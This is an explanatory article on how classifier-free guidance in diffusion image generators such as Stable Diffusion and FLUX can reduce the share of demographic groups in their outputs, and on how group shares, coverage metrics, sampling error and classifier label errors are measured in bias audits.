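# Demographic Underrepresentation in Guided Text-to-Image Generators and How the Amplification of Majority Modes Is Measured

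## How guided image generators work, and what underrepresentation means

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Many of the best-known generators, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. The prompt determines only part of the image. "A photo of a lawyer" specifies the profession but not the lawyer's sex, age, skin colour or clothes, or the room. Each run starts from fresh noise, so these details could differ every time. Yet a user who requests a hundred lawyers may get nearly a hundred men of the same age in the same dark suit, although real lawyers vary much more. The reason may lie in the pictures the model learned from, the way the program samples from the model, or changes a developer made afterwards.

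### From noise to image

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) describes how to train a diffusion model. Developers draw a training image and a noise level, mix that much random noise into the image, and have a neural network estimate the noise from the mixture alone. Training reduces the mean squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise. After enough repetitions, the network gives usable estimates at every noise level, from faint grain to pure static.

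Generation goes in the opposite direction, from noise to image. The sampler, the procedure that repeatedly calls the network, starts with random noise. In each round, it uses the network to estimate the noise in the current image, removes a little of it, and feeds the result back in. A few dozen rounds are usually enough. Some samplers add a little fresh noise between rounds, while others are deterministic, so the starting noise alone determines the image for a given prompt.

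Early in this process, the static is compatible with many finished pictures, and the squared-error training makes the network's estimate an average over all of them, weighted by how common each was in the training data. Random variation in the noise then steers each run towards one kind of picture or another. Ho and Salimans (2022) state in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that if the model is correct, the samples follow the distribution of the data as the number of steps grows. Over many runs, aPerfect model sampled this way would therefore show women lawyers as often as the training images of lawyers do, but actual networks only approximate this.

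A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which the network takes as a further input. In Stable Diffusion 1, the encoder is a frozen copy of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 use rectified flow, which connects noise and image with a straight line and is closely related to the scheme above. Guidance acts on these models' predictions in the same way.

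### Guidance

Feeding in the prompt turns out to be a rather weak way of making the picture match it. Developers therefore strengthen the prompt's influence while the sampler runs, and the technique for doing so is guidance. The form in general use, classifier-free guidance, comes from Ho and Salimans. It needs two predictions from one network. During training they replaced the label of an image, with a fixed probability, by an empty label. For a text-to-image model an empty caption does the same job, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains. Dropping the label 10 or 20 per cent of the time worked about equally well, and 50 per cent worked worse. The network then has a prediction for "a photo of a lawyer" and another for a picture of nothing in particular. This prediction for the empty prompt is the unconditional branch. At every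 step the program computes both and combines them:

ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + w · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here x is the current noisy image, c is the prompt and ∅ is the empty prompt. ε(x, c) is the network's estimate of the noise with the prompt, ε(x, ∅) is its estimate without the prompt, and ε̂ is the estimate the sampler uses. The guidance scale is w. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 the two ε(x, ∅) terms cancel, which leaves ordinary prompted sampling without guidance. Above 1, ε̂ moves past ε(x, c), away from ε(x, ∅).

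An invented example shows the size of the effect. One of the many numbers that make up an image is currently 0.90, at a noise level where the mixture is 0.8 times the clean value plus 0.6 times the noise. The network estimates the noise in this number as 0.20 with the empty prompt and 0.30 with the lawyer prompt. At w = 7.5, the guided estimate is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, so the estimated clean value is (0.90 − 0.6 × 0.95) / 0.8 ≈ 0.41. A deterministic sampler then mixes this clean value with the same noise estimate at the next, lower noise level. If that level uses 0.96 times the clean value plus 0.28 times the noise, the new number is about 0.66.

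| w | Guided noise estimate | Implied clean value | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (prompt ignored) | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1 (no guidance) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 7.5 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

Real steps are smaller than this one, but the generator takes dozens of them, and guidance acts at each. Guidance has no effect where the two predictions agree, because their difference is zero. It magnifies only what the prompt changes, including whatever the model has learned to associate with the word "lawyer", such as law books, dark suits and possibly men.

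Classifier guidance is the older form. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a separate classifier on noisy images, so that for any x it returns p(y | x), the probability that x belongs to class y. Its gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which small changes to x raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. The sampler uses

ε̂ = ε(x) − s · σ · ∇ log p(y | x)

where σ is the amount of noise in x and s the strength of the push. With a model that received no class labels of its own, s = 1 gave disappointing results: the classifier assigned the finished images a probability of around 50 per cent for the intended class, yet to the eye they did not belong to it. Larger values brought the probability close to 100 per cent and the pictures into line. The reason is that multiplying the gradient by s has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the power s. Take two images to which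 the classifier assigns 0.9 and 0.6. At s = 1 it favours the former by a factor of 1.5, and at s = 10 by a factor of about 58. Dhariwal and Nichol accordingly describe a larger scale as concentrating on the modes of the classifier, with higher fidelity and less diversity as the likely result.

A classifier handles only a fixed set of classes, which makes it a poor fit for free text, and it needs its own training run on noisy images. Ho and Salimans also worried that the gains from classifier guidance might be partly spurious, because following a classifier's gradient resembles an attack designed to fool a classifier, and the standard quality scores themselves rely on one. Their method removes the separate classifier and uses the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, which by Bayes' rule can replace the classifier's gradient. In both forms, the target is a distribution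 proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)^w, that is, all images reweighted by how well they fit the prompt. The target only approximates the actual output. Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, work through an example with two clusters in which the guided samples are more tightly concentrated than the reweighting implies, because guidance acts at every noise level and its effects accumulate.

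### Scales and how papers count them

Papers define the guidance weight w differently. Ho and Salimans write the guided estimate as (1 + w) · ε(x, c) − w · ε(x, ∅), so w = 0 means ordinary sampling with the prompt and no guidance. The formula above follows the paper on Google's Imagen model, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), in which w = 1 means no guidance and w = 0 means the prompt has no effect. Adding 1 to a weight in Ho and Salimans's convention gives the Imagen weight. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) uses λ instead, and λ = 0 also means that the signal has no effect. For classifier guidance, the conversion depends on whether the model already receives the class label. If it does, strength s corresponds in theory to w = s + 1 in Imagen's convention.

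Software adds to the confusion. Diffusers, a widely used open-source library from the company Hugging Face, implements both formulas. According to Hugging Face's *Guiders*, one switch moves between them, with a common default of 7.5 and a typical range of 1 to 20. A user who flips the switch and leaves the number alone has raised the scale by one without noticing. The defaults for individual models appear in Hugging Face's *Text-to-image*, *Stable Diffusion 3* and *Flux2* pages, and in Hugging Face's entry for Sana, a model from Nvidia:

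| Model | Default scale (1 = no guidance) | Default number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 7.5 | 50 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 7.0 | 28 |
| Sana | 4.5 | 20 |
| FLUX.2 | 4.0 | 50 |

FLUX.2's guidance scale of 4.0 works somewhat differently from the others because the model's main version is guidance-distilled. The developers trained the network to imitate the result of classifier-free guidance in a single prediction, with the scale as one of its inputs, so the program does no subtraction when it runs. Some fast versions, distilled to run in a few steps, ignore the scale, so users cannot turn guidance down.

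### Prompt match against variety

Users and developers raise the scale because doing so improves the pictures, up to a point. The Imagen paper reports that the model depends critically on guidance to follow text at all. *GLIDE* (2021), OpenAI's paper on an early text-to-image diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters, compared classifier-free guidance with a method that used CLIP in place of the classifier. Human raters and automatic scores both favoured classifier-free guidance. Hugging Face warns of oversaturated colours and lower image quality at high values, and Ho and Salimans noticed saturated colours in their own samples at w = 4.

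Guidance reduces the variety of the generated images. Dhariwal and Nichol measured this on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using a model that already received the class label. Precision is the fraction of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall is the fraction of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the two sets as a whole, and lower is better.

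| Classifier guidance | Approximate w | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 10.94 |
| strength 1 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 4.59 |
| strength 10 | 11 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 9.11 |

Recall roughly halves from the top row to the bottom. FID improves and then worsens, because it measures both fidelity and variety. Classifier-free guidance shows the same pattern. On 64 × 64 pixel ImageNet images, Ho and Salimans got their best FID, 1.55, at w = 1.1 (0.1 in their notation). FID rose to 12.6 at w = 2 and 26.2 at w = 5. Over the same range, the Inception Score, which is higher for images that a classifier recognises with confidence, rose from 66 to 260. The Inception Score doesn't measure variety within a class, so a model that kept producing the same excellent image of a malamute could do well on it.

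Current text-to-image models default to guidance scales between 4 and 7.5, far above these optima. The comparison is loose, since these models are conditioned on sentences rather than class labels and also differ in size and training. The same scale can also reduce diversity more in one model than in another. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), OpenAI researchers had people compare their unCLIP system with GLIDE at several guidance scales. At the high scales needed for photorealism, unCLIP kept more diversity, with about the same realism and match to the caption. Still, newer systems also lose diversity as guidance increases. Chen and colleagues show samples for a caption about a man making pizzas in a kitchen, at w = 2 and w = 9. The stronger setting sharpens the pictures, but it also changes their composition, style and placement of objects, and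 makes them more alike.

These figures don't show which images disappear. A fall in recall could reflect a loss of camera angles as easily as a loss of kinds of people. In their discussion, Ho and Salimans warn that diversity matters in applications where parts of the data are already underrepresented, and that reducing it could do harm in deployed models.

### Groups, shares and modes

Here, a group is a set of people who share a visible attribute, such as women or people with dark skin. The attribute is always a perceived one, because the people in generated pictures do not exist and have no identity to ask about. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) make this point about gender in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*. In the 36 papers they reviewed, gender means the gender a figure appears to present, and only 6 of the papers looked beyond two genders. The papers also covered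 attributes unevenly, with 32 dealing with gender and 6 with culture or geography.

The group share is the fraction of images for a prompt that a person or an image classifier judges to show a given group. If 24 of 200 pictures of a lawyer show a woman, the share of women is 12 per cent. The representation gap is that share minus the group's share in a reference distribution, which could be equal shares, workforce figures, the training images or the unguided model's output. The size of the gap depends on the reference. In this example, it is −18 percentage points against a training set in which 30 per cent of the lawyers are women, and −38 against equal shares.

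Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, define the same quantity formally and split it in two:

Q_w − T = (Q_w − Q_ref) + (Q_ref − T)

Q_w is the group's share at scale w, T is its share in the reference distribution, and Q_ref is its share at a chosen reference scale. The model bias is Q_ref − T, and the guidance bias is Q_w − Q_ref. Suppose the generator with 12 per cent women among its lawyers had shown 22 per cent at w = 1, and the training set had 30 per cent. With w = 1 as the reference scale, the model bias is −8 points and the guidance bias is −10. For an ordinary model, the natural reference scale is 1, where guidance is off. For a model already adjusted to be fair, Kim and colleagues use the scale at which the adjustment was made. The two biases always add up to the total gap, Q_w − T, but the size of each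 depends on the reference scale.

A mode is a cluster of similar images within a distribution, such as men at a desk in front of law books or women in a courtroom. A demographic group may occupy several modes or only part of one. Mode coverage is how much of the variety in the reference images also appears in the generated ones.

Critics of image generators make three distinct complaints: a group appears too rarely, it appears in a stereotyped way, or its members all look alike. As examples of stereotyping, Wan and colleagues list studies of ties on men and handbags on women, and of pictures of Africa that signal poverty. Each problem can occur without the others. A generator might show women as half of its lawyers but give them all the same face, hairstyle and pose. It might also show only five women in every hundred lawyers, but vary their appearance and avoid caricature. Strictly, underrepresentation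 means that a group appears too rarely, and it is measured by the group's share of the images. Sameness reflects poor mode coverage, and it affects how often a minority appears when the missing modes are the ones that contain most of its members. Stereotyped depiction has to be measured in other ways, because counting faces does not detect it.

### Where a gap can arise

A group's representation can fall or rise at many points between the photographs on the web and the picture on a user's screen.

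- The training images may contain few members of the group for a given word. Stable Diffusion 1 learned from a subset of LAION-5B, a vast collection of captioned images from the web.
- Filtering removes images before training, for instance sexual or low-quality ones, and it may remove more of one group than of another. A filter can also act at the far end. Stable Diffusion 1 comes with a safety checker that flags finished pictures as possibly offensive, and if it flags one group more often, users see less of that group.
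- Captions tie words to pictures. If people write "female lawyer" under photographs of women and plain "lawyer" under photographs of men, the plain word comes to stand for men. Training captions also tend to be more detailed than the short prompts that auditors use, which can produce a gap of its own.
- The trained model is an approximation, and it may fit common images better than rare ones. The text encoder brings in associations from its own, separate training.
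- Guidance alters the proportions in which the model's images come out, by an amount that depends on the scale.
- Other sampler settings may matter too. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, varied the number of steps, the numerical method and the amount of fresh noise while leaving the trained model untouched, and found that sampler settings could weaken a bias as well as strengthen it.
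- Later tuning changes the model after its main training, whether to please human raters, to make it faster or to correct a bias that someone has noticed.
- Hidden prompt changes give the model a text that the user did not write. FLUX.2 offers an open version of this, an optional "caption upsampling" that expands the prompt first. In a commercial product the rewriting may happen out of sight.

Several of these influences can affect the same picture, and an outsider's ability to separate them depends on what they can access. Anyone who has a model's weights can rerun the same prompts from the same starting noise and change only the guidance scale, or only the number of steps. Isolating the effect of the training images requires access to those images, or a model trained from scratch on a collection whose demographic makeup is known. With a closed commercial service, outsiders can often examine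 only the finished pictures, which reflect all of these influences together.

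## How group shares and mode coverage are measured

To audit a generator, an auditor chooses prompts, generates many images for each, labels the people in them, and compares the resulting group shares with a reference distribution. A careless choice at any step can change the result by more than the gap under study. Mode coverage metrics instead compare whole sets of images without labelling the people in them.

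### Prompts and images

Most auditors fill in a template such as "a photo of a [profession]" without mentioning gender or race. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) also describes the reverse test, in which the prompt specifies a woman or a man and the auditor compares the objects and backgrounds. That test is useful for studying stereotyped depiction, but measuring a group's share requires a prompt that doesn't specify the group.

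Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a group's share of the images. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, had people label about 2,000 Stable Diffusion faces by gender. Women made up 18.6 per cent of the faces generated from "a photo with the face of an individual" and 54.8 per cent of those generated from "a photo with the face of a person". A share therefore describes a generator's output for a particular prompt, and a claim about the generator in general requires results from many prompts.

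Auditors often add words to their prompts to make the images easier to label. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, asked for "one real person" to avoid crowds and cartoons. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, asked for a symmetrical portrait with a neutral expression, in the style of an ID photo. A user who types only "a lawyer" may get different proportions of each group.

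An auditor with a fixed budget must choose between many prompts and many images per prompt. Lyu and colleagues generated 20 images for each of 100 prompts on three models. Mucher and colleagues used 150 prompts, built from occupations, places and surnames, with 100 images each. Balestri (2026) used only four prompts in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, but ran each one 400 times on two commercial generators. He fixed the image size and left every other setting at its default, as an ordinary user would.

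### Labelling the people

Labeling thousands of images by hand takes time and money, so most auditors use software. Some run a classifier trained on faces. Others use CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to check whether an image is closer to "a photo of a woman" or "a photo of a man". A third option is a model that answers questions about images, such as LLaVA. Roos and colleagues gave LLaVA their images with the question "Is the person a male?" and kept only those for which it returned "yes" or "no".

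Some images cannot be classified by gender. In the set Lyu and colleagues labelled by hand, about 64 per cent showed a man and 24 per cent a woman. The remaining 12 per cent or so showed several people, nobody, or someone without a visible face. Leaving these out puts the share of women at about 27 per cent, while counting them all as women would put it at 36 per cent. Roos and colleagues discarded any Stable Diffusion image without exactly one clearly detected face. This is a sensible rule, but it means their shares describe only the images they kept.

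### Choosing a reference

Suppose that women make up 40 per cent of working lawyers but only 20 per cent of the lawyers in a model's training images. Without guidance the model shows 14 per cent women, and at its default guidance scale it shows 5 per cent. These invented figures give four different gaps:

| Reference distribution | Women in the reference | Gap at 5% women | What the gap measures |
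|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −45 points | distance from parity |
| Workforce figures | 40% | −35 points | departure from the real profession |
| Training images | 20% | −15 points | bias amplification |
| Unguided model | 14% | −9 points | the part due to guidance |

Equal group shares are a popular benchmark partly because they require no population data. But the benchmark is based on a view of what a generator ought to show, and a model that matched real-world group shares would fail it for most professions.

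Comparing the pictures with workforce and census figures measures how far they differ from a particular population, so the result depends on the country. Mucher and colleagues compared their images with US figures and point out that one model's large number of Asian faces would differ less from global figures. They don't recommend that generators match the census. About 5 per cent of US lawyers are Black, and whether a generator should reproduce that figure is a question of values.

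A gap from workforce figures does not prove that the model amplified a skew in its training data. In the example above, a generator that showed 20 per cent women would fall 20 points short of the workforce while exactly matching the share in its training images. One that showed 25 per cent would still fall 15 points short, even though it reduced the skew in its training data. Roos and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work that compared Stable Diffusion with real-world statistics and reported amplification. If the model only copies a skew, developers need to change the data, but if it adds to the skew, they need to look at training and sampling.

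The training images are therefore the right reference for amplification, but they are hard to use. Someone has to find the lawyers among a vast number of captioned pictures, label them in the same way as the outputs, and decide which captions correspond to a short prompt. Roos and colleagues chose not to estimate group shares in the training images for Stable Diffusion. They measured only how the output changed with the sampler settings, which requires only comparing the model's outputs at different settings. Comparing guided and unguided outputs likewise measures the effect of guidance, whatever the training data contained.

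### Measures of group shares

No standard set of measures exists, as both Wan and colleagues and Wu and colleagues complain in their surveys. Benchmarks can therefore disagree about the same model. Wu and colleagues report that one benchmark found only slight gender bias in OpenAI's DALL-E 2, while another placed it among the more severely biased models. The benchmarks differed in their prompts, labelling and formulas.

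Many of the formulas are closely related, and one example is enough to compare them. In this example, 80 per cent of the lawyers in the reference are men and 20 per cent are women, while the output has 95 per cent men and 5 per cent women.

| Measure | Reference (80/20) | Output (95/5) |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share | 20% | 5% |
| Distance from 50% | 30 points | 45 points |
| Total variation distance from the reference | 0 | 0.15 |
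| Odds of a man | 4 | 19 |
| Entropy | 0.72 bits | 0.29 bits |

The percentage-point gap is 5 − 20 = −15, and the negative sign shows that the group lost share. Averaging gaps over prompts can mislead an auditor because positive and negative gaps cancel. For example, a generator that depicts every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman averages 50 per cent women across the two prompts.

Using the absolute distance from 50 per cent avoids the cancellation. Lyu and colleagues use a version of this measure. For each prompt, they divide the absolute difference between the numbers of men and women by their sum, then average the results over prompts. For two groups, this is twice the distance from 50 per cent, expressed as a fraction, so the output above scores 0.9.

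Total variation distance extends the comparison to any number of groups and any reference. For the shares P in the output and Q in the reference, it is

TVD = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over the groups x. In the example this gives ½ · (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. The number has a concrete meaning: 15 images in every hundred would have to show someone from the other group for the shares to match. It has no direction, so an output with 35 per cent women would also score 0.15. Nor does it give small groups extra weight. A group with 2 per cent of the reference can vanish altogether and add only 0.02 to the total, if its images go to the other groups.

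The odds are the majority's share divided by the minority's. When the majority's share rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the odds rise from 80/20 = 4 to 95/5 = 19, nearly fivefold. A fall from 50 to 35 per cent women is also a change of 15 percentage points, but the odds of a man rise only from 1 to about 1.9. The change in points measures how many images changed, whereas the odds reflect how much of its original share the minority lost, which is three quarters in the first example.

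Entropy measures how evenly the images spread over the groups:

H = −Σ P(x) · log₂ P(x)

Entropy is 1 bit for two equal groups and 0 for a single group. The fall from 0.72 to 0.29 bits means that the output has become more concentrated in one group. Entropy does not compare the output with a reference distribution or depend on which group is larger, so an output with 95 per cent women would also give 0.29 bits.

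Roos and colleagues measure bias as the share of generated images that are bias-aligned, ρ. An image is bias-aligned if it shows someone from the group that the training data associates with the prompt, such as a male surgeon or a female nurse. To estimate ρ, they generate the same number of images for each prompt and divide the number of aligned images by the total. Male surgeons and female nurses both raise ρ, so opposite stereotypes don't cancel out. If ρ is 0.80 in the training data and 0.95 in the output, the model has amplified the bias by 15 percentage points.

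To measure the effect of guidance, Kim and colleagues use the range, a group's highest share across several guidance scales minus its lowest. The range measures only the effect of changing the scale, not fairness at any one setting, so a generator that shows 5 per cent women at every scale has a range of zero. They therefore also report the average and the worst distance from 50 per cent across the scales.

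Ranges from different models are hard to compare because the models were tested at different guidance scales. Kim and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 at scales from 2.5 to 12.5, Stable Diffusion 3 from 1.5 to 7.5, and FLUX.2 from 1 to 5. They found that most of the guidance bias arises at low scales, which the tests of Stable Diffusion 1.5 left out, so its range understates the total effect of switching guidance on.

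### Measures of coverage

Coverage measures first use a neural network trained for some other purpose to turn each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Similar images should have embeddings that lie close together. The measures then compare the embeddings of real images with those of generated ones.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, summarises each cloud by its centre and spread:

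FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average embeddings of the real and generated images, Σ_r and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, which describe the spread, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A shift from 80/20 to 95/5 changes both the centre and the spread, so FID usually rises, but blurred backgrounds or a different camera angle can raise it too. If the real images are 80 per cent men, a generator that shows equal shares gets a worse FID for doing so. Kim and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the reference images to match the target shares before computing FID.

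Precision measures the realism of generated images, and recall measures their variety. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) explains the commonly used version, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues published in 2019. Recall uses a sphere around each generated image that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the generated images. It is the fraction of real images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Precision swaps the roles of real and generated images, so it is the fraction of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere around a real image.

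Naeem and colleagues show that outliers can distort these measures. A few isolated generated images get very large spheres, because their neighbours are far away, and those spheres can contain many real images that the generator never came close to producing. Malformed pictures can therefore raise recall. Since guidance tends to remove such pictures, part of the fall in recall at higher guidance scales could come from better images rather than lost variety.

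Naeem and colleagues propose density and coverage instead, and draw the spheres only around real images:

density = (1 / kM) · Σ_j (number of real images whose sphere contains generated image j)

coverage = (number of real images whose sphere contains at least one generated image) / N

M is the number of generated images and N the number of real ones. Density measures realism and can exceed 1 when the generated images crowd into the densest parts of the real cloud. Coverage measures variety and runs from 0 to 1. (In this narrow sense it is one way of estimating mode coverage, not a synonym for it.)

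Recall and coverage both measure whether generated images reach a region, not how many land there. In the 80/20 example, suppose an auditor has 10,000 real images of lawyers, 2,000 of them showing women, and 10,000 generated images, 500 of them showing women. Recall may barely change, because the generated images of women are sparser, so their spheres are larger and together can still contain nearly all the real images of women.

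The effect on coverage can be worked out. Naeem and colleagues prove that when both sets follow the same distribution, the expected coverage is

1 − [(N−1)···(N−k)] / [(M+N−1)···(M+N−k)]

With equal numbers of real and generated images and the recommended setting of k = 5, coverage is about 0.97. If men and women form separate clusters, and the generated women are as varied as the real ones but fewer, the formula applies to each cluster separately. It gives 0.98 for the men and 0.67 for the women, or 0.92 overall. Coverage has therefore fallen by 5 points, although the women have lost three quarters of their share. If the auditor generates 100,000 images instead of 10,000, the 5,000 generated women are enough to cover almost every real one, and coverage rises to nearly 1 even though the shares are still 95/5.

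The same calculation suggests fixing this by computing coverage separately for each group. A drop from 0.97 to 0.67 among the women is easy to notice, but measuring it requires group labels, which coverage measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested this weakness directly by running six pairs of realism and variety measures, including the two above, through a set of artificial tests with known answers. In one test, the real data has ten clusters, and the generated data loses nine of them, either one at a time or by shrinking all nine at once. Shrinking all nine at once resembles a generator that still shows every group but favours one. Every measure failed many of the tests, often on the basic property it was meant to capture. The tests use simple mathematical distributions rather than photographs, so a measure that fails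 them may still rank two image generators correctly, but a small difference in recall is weak evidence of a difference in how generators represent people.

Coverage can also move the wrong way. According to *Enhancing Stability in Training Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks via Selective Data Matching* (2021), DeVries and colleagues saw coverage improve after they greatly reduced the diversity of the training set. The remaining images may have been easier to learn, so more of the generated images came close enough to a real one to count.

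All these measures miss differences that the embedding fails to capture. The embedding usually comes from a network trained to recognise ImageNet categories. Such a network may place a man and a woman in the same suit and pose closer together than two women in different rooms. The measures would then barely change when the demographic mix of the images changes.

The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng, needs no real images at all. It starts from a table K of the similarity between every pair of n generated images, with 1 for an image and itself. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

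exp(−Σ λᵢ · ln λᵢ)

This score behaves like a count of the distinct images in the set. It equals n for n images with nothing in common and 1 if all are identical. Suppose that all the men look the same, all the women look the same, and the two groups have nothing in common. The score then falls from 1.65 at an 80/20 split to 1.22 at 95/5, so in principle it responds to group shares. If the embedding puts the similarity between a man and a woman at 0.8, the score falls only from 1.26 to 1.09. In real pictures, differences in clothes and scenery can easily outweigh that drop. Because it uses no reference set, the score also rises with variety of any kind, including malformed faces.

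Measuring similarity within a group tests the complaint that generated members of a group all look alike. Mucher and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between image embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They subtract the average similarity between groups from the average within a group, and call the difference the homogeneity gap. They calculate it from CLIP embeddings, which capture style and composition, and again from embeddings of the face alone. A group's share could fall from 20 to 5 per cent without changing the gap, because the gap is based on averages over pairs of images. The face version also depends on the face network, which may place some groups' faces closer together than others'. Running real photographs through the same network would show how much of the gap comes from the generator.

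### Sampling error

A share estimated from a limited number of images is uncertain even if every label is correct. The usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n the number of images. It is widest at a share of 50 per cent:

| Images per prompt | Margin for one share | Margin for the difference between two shares |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±21.9 points | ±31.0 points |
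| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±13.9 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.4 points |

The last column assumes two independent sets of images, such as images from two guidance scales. Reusing the same starting noise at both scales usually narrows the margin, because the images then come in related pairs.

The simple formula works badly for rare groups. Roos and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated from the exact probabilities of each count. If 5 of 100 images show women, the interval runs from 1.6 to 11.3 per cent. If none do, its upper limit is 3.6 per cent, so an auditor who finds no members of a group can't conclude that the generator never shows them. Roos and colleagues kept between 650 and about 7,200 Stable Diffusion images per setting, which is enough to detect differences of a few percentage points.

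Chance also inflates measures that ignore the sign, because deviations in opposite directions don't cancel out. A perfectly fair generator tested with 20 images per prompt will sometimes produce 12 men and 8 women and sometimes the reverse, and both count as bias. Its expected score is about 0.18 rather than 0 on the formula that Lyu and colleagues use. The range across guidance scales has the same defect. If the true share is 50 per cent at all five scales and an auditor estimates it from 100 independent images at each, the average range is still 11.6 percentage points. Small ranges and bias scores therefore need to be compared with what chance alone would produce.

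Generating more images per prompt does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. Mucher and colleagues report an average total variation distance from the census of 0.310 for one model, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.309 to 0.320. The distance varies widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.174. Treating the 150 prompts as a sample of all those they could have used widens the margin of error to about ±0.03. Another model in the same audit scored 0.312, so the two are effectively tied.

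### Errors in the labels

Classifier errors do not cancel when one group is much larger than the other. Take a classifier that is 96 per cent accurate for both men and women, and 100 lawyers of whom 5 are women. It correctly labels 4.8 of the women on average, but it also labels 4 per cent of the 95 men as women, which adds 3.8. The reported share is 8.6 per cent, almost three quarters too high. Teo and colleagues write this as

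measured share = p · a₁ + (1 − p) · (1 − a₂)

where p is the true share of the group, a₁ the accuracy on its members and a₂ the accuracy on everyone else. Their method, Classifier Error-Aware Measurement (CLEAM), solves the equation for p:

p = (measured share − (1 − a₂)) / (a₁ + a₂ − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.086 − 0.04) / 0.92 = 0.05, the true value. The same classifier would report a true share of 20 per cent as 22.4 per cent, so a real fall from 20 to 5 per cent, or 15 points, would be measured as a fall from 22.4 to 8.6 per cent, or 13.8 points. An error rate that is equal for both groups therefore makes a guidance effect look smaller than it is.

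Teo and colleagues tested the correction against hand labels. For the Stable Diffusion prompt about "an individual", the share of women was 18.6 per cent by hand labels, 20.3 per cent by CLIP and 18.7 per cent by CLEAM. They describe CLIP's error as 9 per cent, which is relative to the hand-labelled share; the absolute error is 1.7 percentage points. The error was much larger for a weaker classifier on faces from StyleGAN2, an older kind of generator. That classifier estimated 53.2 per cent women, compared with 64.2 per cent by hand labels, and CLEAM corrected the estimate to 63.6 per cent.

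CLEAM's confidence intervals are less convincing. Teo and colleagues drew 30 batches of 400 images from about 2,000 hand-labelled Stable Diffusion images covering four prompts, so the same images recurred. The interval for "an individual" runs from 18.2 to 19.2 per cent, but if each prompt had about 500 images, ordinary sampling error would be about ±3.4 points. The interval describes the labelled collection, and the generator's true share is much less certain.

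The correction also depends on knowing how accurate the classifier is on the images being audited. Teo and colleagues tested CLIP on real portraits of celebrities and found that it classified 99.8 per cent of women and 97.5 per cent of men correctly. In the more varied scenes that Lyu and colleagues labelled, its accuracy was again 97.5 per cent for men but only 90.2 per cent for women. An auditor who used the portrait figures to correct results from such scenes would estimate that a balanced set was about 45 per cent women.

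A classifier that is more accurate for one group than another can overstate or understate a group's share. FairFace, a widely used face classifier, correctly classified 98.7 per cent of the men and 88.3 per cent of the women in the same test. At those rates, it overstates the share of women when the true share is below about 10 per cent and understates it above that. For a generator that produced equal numbers of men and women, it would report 45 per cent women.

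Unclear images caused even larger errors. Lyu and colleagues compared seven automatic detectors with their hand labels. Plain CLIP assigned a gender to every image, including those with no person in them. A variant that dropped uncertain cases also discarded 81 per cent of the clear images, leaving an average of three to four per prompt, few enough for chance alone to produce a high score. It overstated one model's bias score by 27 per cent, although it correctly labelled about 98 per cent of the images it kept. The team then built their own detector, which rejects pictures without a clear face or with a second prominent person and passes the rest to CLIP. Its bias scores came within 1.3 per cent of the hand-labelled ones. But they had designed it by studying the same 6,000 images, so it may do less well on new ones.

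### Race, gender and skin tone by sight

CLEAM assumes that each image has a correct label, which is doubtful for race because a generated face has no ancestry and people disagree about what they see. Mucher and colleagues had two team members and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classify 300 images as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between each person and Gemini. For the Hispanic category, kappa among all three was only 0.463, and most disagreements were over whether an image was Hispanic or White. Better software will not settle these cases, because Hispanic people can have any appearance.

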